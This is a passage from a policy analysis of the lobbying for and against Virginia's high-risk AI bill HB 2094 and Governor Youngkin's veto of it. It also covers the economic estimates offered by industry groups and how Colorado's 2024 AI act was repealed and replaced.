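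Their survey is more relevant. They reported that 65% of small businesses worried about rising litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI laws. A third said they would scale back their use of AI if they had to comply with rules like Colorado's and California's. These answers are evidence of concern, but owners' predictions about rules they have not yet followed are a weak guide to what they would do.

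### The projection of 40,000 lost jobs

Crenshaw and Richards report that the Common Sense Institute, a research group, projected that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in economic output by 2030 because of its 2024 act. The Chamber then used a model from REMI, an economic modeling company, to estimate the effects of applying Colorado's requirements nationwide.

In one of the Chamber's two estimates, small businesses' investment in AI slowed by 0.17%, which could eliminate 92,000 jobs. For the other, the Chamber applied the Institute's projected 1% fall in Colorado's productivity to the whole country and estimated a loss of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP by 2030.

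The second result depends heavily on the 1% figure, and Crenshaw and Richards did not explain why duties for certain automated decisions would lower productivity that much. The state and national estimates are also hard to reconcile. Colorado has a little under 2% of the country's population, so scaling up 40,000 jobs by population would give more than two million nationally, about three times the Chamber's higher figure. There may be good reasons for the difference, but it shows how much the totals depend on the models' assumptions.

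Crenshaw and Richards presented the national figures as the cost of the patchwork. But if every state had Colorado's requirements, companies would face the same rules everywhere. The model therefore estimated the cost of strict regulation, not of differences between states. The estimate is an even weaker guide to HB 2094, which covered fewer systems than Colorado's act.

### What happened to Colorado's law

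Colorado's law did not stay similar to Virginia's bill. Colorado postponed its act from February to June 30, 2026, and the act drew a federal legal challenge and heavy industry criticism, according to Lowenstein Sandler. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the act on April 27. Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, so the 2024 act never took effect.

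Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI law applies to automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that it drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes a narrower law about transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review. People who receive an adverse decision can correct inaccurate data and, in some cases, have a person reconsider the decision, according to EPIC. The law also voids contract terms that make one party cover liability for another's discriminatory use of these tools, so Holland & Knight (2026) advised companies to review their AI contracts immediately.

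This history makes the patchwork argument stronger than it was in March 2025. If Youngkin had signed HB 2094 and legislators had not amended it, its duties would have begun on July 1, 2026, a day after Colorado's original act was due to start. Companies that had planned one compliance program for both states would have found that Colorado no longer required much of it, and that the two states now had different tests for which systems were covered. Virginia might have amended its law too, but companies would have had to prepare without knowing whether it would.

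### Federal preemption and Virginia's HB 797

The Chamber preferred preemption, in which Congress would replace conflicting state rules with a national standard. Crenshaw and Richards called for this in November 2025. The next month, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. EPIC describes Colorado's act as a prime target of the administration, and Holland & Knight links the act's replacement to federal opposition and a lawsuit. But an executive order cannot displace state law by itself, and Congress had not passed the Chamber's national framework by early December 2026. Colorado's new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless a challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays it.

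The patchwork argument was made again in Virginia in 2026, against another AI bill, HB 797. Delegate Griffin told a subcommittee that fifty different state approaches would be unwise and that states with extra rules would lose talent and investment, according to All Virginia News' *Virginia Delegate Opposes House Bill 797 on AI Over Competitiveness Fears* (2026). He also doubted that government could oversee AI well, and cited the ice that had kept him from walking from his Richmond hotel that morning.

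Griffin objected to states acting separately, so the objection would apply to almost any state AI law, including one that copied another state's duties exactly. A company choosing where to sell its software would need to know how duties differed between states and what those differences would cost.

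## Who lobbied, what they asked for and how the veto came about

Two business groups and two policy groups asked Youngkin to veto HB 2094. Other business groups asked legislators to change it, and Verizon and a broadband association supported the amended version. No company or trade association is known to have asked Youngkin to sign it.

### Who asked for a veto

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents companies across the economy, took a harder line as the bill advanced. On January 27, Crenshaw asked a House subcommittee not to pass it "as currently drafted." On February 19, the day the Senate passed its version, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked Youngkin to veto the bill. In this second letter, it added that the bill did not fit with the Virginia Human Rights Act, although the bill had included a clause protecting people's rights under that act since Maldonado filed it.

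Chamber of Progress, which is unrelated to the U.S. Chamber, represents technology companies and calls itself center-left. Kovacevich, its chief executive, used to run public policy at Google and had been a Democratic congressional aide. In his Cardinal News op-ed, *Virginia leads the country in tech talent* (2025), he predicted that courts would probably strike the bill down after taxpayers had paid to defend it, but he gave no legal ground. He also wanted Virginia to strengthen its civil rights laws, which would require new legislation, but he restated this as a different proposal, to "just enforce the laws already on the books."

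His colleague Brianna January argued, according to Andrews, that it is often hard to tell whether discrimination comes from a system's training data or from the person who approves its decision. That is true, but it is a weak objection to HB 2094, because the bill mostly left out decisions that a person had seriously considered and would have required records of how the remaining systems performed.

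The other two requests came from policy groups that do not represent an industry. The R Street Institute wrote on February 20, the day the House accepted the Senate's text, and sent copies to three of Youngkin's senior aides. ALEC Action's *Opposition to Virginia HB2094 (2025)* followed on February 28, asking for a veto of the bill "in its current form" and suggesting borrowing from Utah. This left more room for compromise than R Street did.

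Another think tank, the Center for Data Innovation, opposed the bill shortly before the deadline. Its *Virginia's AI Bill Is a Misfire* (2025) said that signing the bill would be a mistake because its rules were inconsistent and its enforcement unworkable. The center is part of ITIF, where Maldonado later worked.

### Who asked for changes

The Electronic Transactions Association, which represents the payments industry, opposed the bill. In its comment in the Virginia House of Delegates' *Public Comments for HB 2094*, it asked legislators to remove financial services from the list of consequential decisions, arguing that its members already had to follow the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act and state privacy laws.

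The association said the bill might cover harmless uses, such as software that sorts expenses for tax purposes or connects people with financial experts. Neither obviously denies anyone a financial service, so the bill probably would not have covered them. The proposed change would also have excluded automated loan refusals, which are much harder to call low-risk. Legislators kept "a financial or lending service" on the list.

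The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents companies that sell software to other businesses, wrote to legislators three times. It sent *Letter on Virginia's HB 2094* (2025) on January 24, *Letter to Virginia House Appropriations Committee on HB 2094* (2025) on January 28 and *Letter Regarding Virginia's House Bill 2094* (2025) on February 12, when a Senate committee rewrote the bill.

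BSA's *Statement on Governor Youngkin's Veto of HB 2094* (2025) said the bill had "focused on the right set of issues" and praised legislators for using stakeholders' input. It also thanked Youngkin for his careful consideration and urged caution about regulating AI. BSA was more sympathetic to the bill than the U.S. Chamber, but it did not say Youngkin should have signed it.

TechNet, another technology trade association, also commented on HB 2094. The Virginia House of Delegates' *Public Comments for 01/27/2025 Communications, Technology and Innovation* (2025) shows that TechNet commented on at least six other bills for the same meeting, so this comment may have been fairly routine.

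Stefan Padfield of the National Center for Public Policy Research, a conservative think tank, objected to a clause that let businesses widen an applicant pool to increase diversity. He called this discrimination in the name of preventing discrimination, but the clause stayed in the bill.

### What changed between the filed bill and the final one

The Virginia General Assembly changed the bill a good deal between January 7 and its final passage. Many changes helped businesses, but some added to their duties.

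| Subject | Bill as filed | Final bill | Effect on businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributors and integrators | Distributors had to withdraw or recall systems that broke the rules; integrators had to adopt a use policy and give notices | No separate duties | Easier |
| Cost and terms of a service | Covered | Not covered | Easier |
| Training data | Developers had to document possible biases in data sources and how they addressed them | No such requirement | Easier |
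| Reasons and appeals | After any adverse decision | Only if the decision used data the consumer had not supplied directly | Easier |
| Banks | Excused only if a regulator's rules were as strict as the bill and required regular audits | Excused under any published rules or guidance on high-risk AI | Easier |
| Developers' general duty of care | None | Reasonable care to protect consumers from discrimination | Harder |
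| Assessment of a significant update | Up to 90 days after the update became available | Before using the update for a consequential decision | Harder |
| Deployer's size and costs | Considered in judging its risk management program | Not mentioned | Harder for small firms |

The House committee's January 27 rewrite dropped any mention of a deployer's size and costs. This weakens the claim that the bill accommodated small firms, and it gave the U.S. Chamber better grounds for its complaint about small businesses. But the rewrite also loosened the standard for everyone, because a program no longer had to be "at least as stringent" as a recognized framework, only reasonable in light of one.

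The payments industry may have won part of what it wanted. The final bill extended banks' exemption to their service providers, which could have included a payments company working for a bank.

Responsibility for the other changes is less clear. The House committee removed the distributors' duties and the words "cost or terms" three days after BSA's first letter. That timing is consistent with industry influence, but Maldonado had been negotiating for more than a year, so legislators could have agreed to these changes before BSA wrote.

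### The business case for the bill

Maldonado told a Senate committee on February 12 that she had worked with "tens and tens of stakeholders." She said everyone who had approached the senators had gained something from the bill and failed to get something else into it. She later described the bill as a balance between perspectives that are "often diametrically opposed," according to Pluribus News' *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push* (2025). The changes to the text support her account, since businesses won narrower duties but did not get rid of impact assessments or the duty of care.

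The Transparency Coalition pointed to the clarity of the bill's named standards. Its co-founder Jai Jaisimha also said that people need transparency and accountability from AI companies before they can trust the technology and benefit fully from it. This is plausible for a product such as tenant screening, where a vendor with a reputation for unfairness could lose customers. But the coalition is a nonprofit concerned with AI's risks, so its support does not show that companies found the argument convincing.

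Maldonado also argued that legislation would outlast Youngkin's executive action on AI. The Washington Examiner quoted her as wanting requirements "that don't expire depending on who's in office." Companies deciding whether to build a compliance program would value that stability, although Colorado's experience suggests that she overestimated how stable legislation is.

Verizon and the Broadband Association of Virginia supported the amended bill, which was the closest the industry came to an endorsement. This is weaker than asking the governor to sign it, because a company that expects a bill to pass may support a milder version while still preferring no bill.

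### Venture capital and Virginia's own business groups

Venture capital firms were campaigning against state AI laws at the time. Transparency Coalition's *Virginia Gov. Youngkin signs one AI bill, vetoes another* (2025) singled out Andreessen Horowitz for especially aggressive lobbying, but it described the firm's general campaign and did not say that the firm had lobbied on HB 2094. The firm has no known public statement on the bill. ALEC Action borrowed the firm's argument about "Little Tech," which shows that the firm's ideas reached the debate but not that the firm took part.

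The Virginia Chamber of Commerce, the Northern Virginia Technology Council and individual startups also made no known public statements on HB 2094, and none of them appears among those who filed written comments with the House. This is a little surprising, because national organizations warned on behalf of the state's startups that the bill would devastate them.

Virginia companies may have lobbied privately or relied on their national associations. VPAP's page on the bill lists votes and dates but not lobbying spending, so the size of the campaign is unclear.

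### From the letters to the veto

The U.S. Chamber, R Street and ALEC Action had written to Youngkin before the legislature sent him the final bill on March 11. He had until 11:59 p.m. on March 24 to act and had not taken a public position. On March 19, the day Kovacevich's op-ed appeared, a spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the governor was still reviewing many of the 900 bills on his desk.

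In a reply to Kovacevich published by Cardinal News (2025) on March 24, Renee Ding asked Youngkin to approve the bill. She said that legislators had written it with "thorough industry input" and that it covered systems that make decisions without human input, which was a fairly good summary of its scope. Her reply probably came too late to matter. Youngkin vetoed the bill that day, a few hours before the deadline, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Virginia Governor Vetoes High-Risk AI Bill*.

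Youngkin could have returned the bill with amendments instead of vetoing it (Andrews, 2025, *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill*). Maldonado had told colleagues in February that she was open to more changes, and the legislature was due to meet on April 2 to consider the governor's amendments and vetoes. He could have proposed, for example, exempting small firms or restoring the language about a deployer's size and costs.

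Overriding the veto was never likely. It required a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and the bill had passed 14 votes short of that in the House and six short in the Senate. The House sustained the veto on April 2, so the bill did not become law.

### Whether lobbying explains the veto

Governor Youngkin's veto message makes several of the same arguments as the letters, but most of the shared wording is too common to show that his staff copied it. He called the bill "burdensome," as R Street had. He said that many laws already protected consumers, which was also the U.S. Chamber's main point. He worried about small firms without "large legal compliance departments," and ALEC Action had written that large companies have "extensive resources to comply."

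The closest match is Youngkin's warning about "stifling the AI industry as it is taking off." R Street's letter had quoted Vice President JD Vance, who said in Paris on February 11 that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off." Youngkin's staff may have taken the phrase from the letter or from Vance's speech, but either way the veto message seems to echo the Trump administration's language.

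Other parts of the message look more like Youngkin's own. He listed libel among the existing protections, but none of the three letters mentioned it. He signed HB 2124 the same day, another of Maldonado's bills, which extended libel and slander law to AI-generated content. He also cited his goal of helping launch 10,000 startups, which he said Virginia had reached in August 2024.

The veto message left out some of the opponents' favorite arguments, with no mention of a patchwork of state laws, Colorado, Europe, China or the $290 million cost estimate. It also did not mention President Trump, although R Street had argued at length that the bill conflicted with his January order on AI.

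Youngkin's record makes the veto unsurprising but does not fully explain it. His AI order, which StateScoop's *Virginia Governor Youngkin vetoes AI discrimination bill* dates to January 2024, set rules for state agencies a year before Trump returned to office. The order shows that he accepted some safeguards on AI, but not whether he would accept duties for private companies. His decision to sign HB 2124 is better evidence of his views on those duties. He was willing to let people sue over particular misuses of AI, but he vetoed the bill that would have required businesses to assess their systems in advance.

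Andrews and Frankfurt Kurnit both noted that federal policy pointed the same way. Republicans outside Virginia were also moving away from this kind of bill. In March, the Texas representative Giovanni Capriglione abandoned a bill based on Colorado's law and introduced one focused mainly on the government's own use of AI. Lobbying over HB 2094 cannot explain this shift, though national lobbying might.

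The simplest explanation for the veto is partisanship. Youngkin was a Republican, and the bill had passed along party lines, according to Pluribus News. He probably would have vetoed it without the letters. They may have reinforced his view and supplied some of his arguments, but nothing public shows that they changed his mind. If his main objection had been the bill's cost to small firms, he could have proposed amendments to reduce it. He proposed none, which suggests that he objected to the bill's whole approach.

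EPIC had told senators it would "oppose unless amended," and Consumer Reports had taken the same position. Youngkin could therefore veto a consumer protection bill without much criticism from two of the best-known consumer advocates.

### Reactions

Both groups stood by their criticism after the veto. Kara Williams of EPIC said the group was "pleased to see it vetoed" because the bill had too many loopholes. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports said legislators who wanted to protect their constituents should be "setting their sights higher." The two groups' reasons for opposing the bill were nearly opposite to the U.S. Chamber's, so the two sides had no common position on what should replace it.

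Maldonado said she was disappointed. She seems to have expected the veto, because the week before she had told the radio program *1A* that she was prepared to reintroduce the bill in 2026. She pointed to social media as an example of what happens when legislators fail to keep up with technology.

Supporters of similar bills elsewhere played down the defeat. Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Pluribus News that short sessions and budget crises were holding back bills in other states, but that stronger ones were still pending in California, Massachusetts and New York. "I don't think the sands are shifting," he said, "although that's certainly the impression industry has tried to create." Fourteen months later, Colorado decided to replace its own act, which suggests that he was too optimistic.
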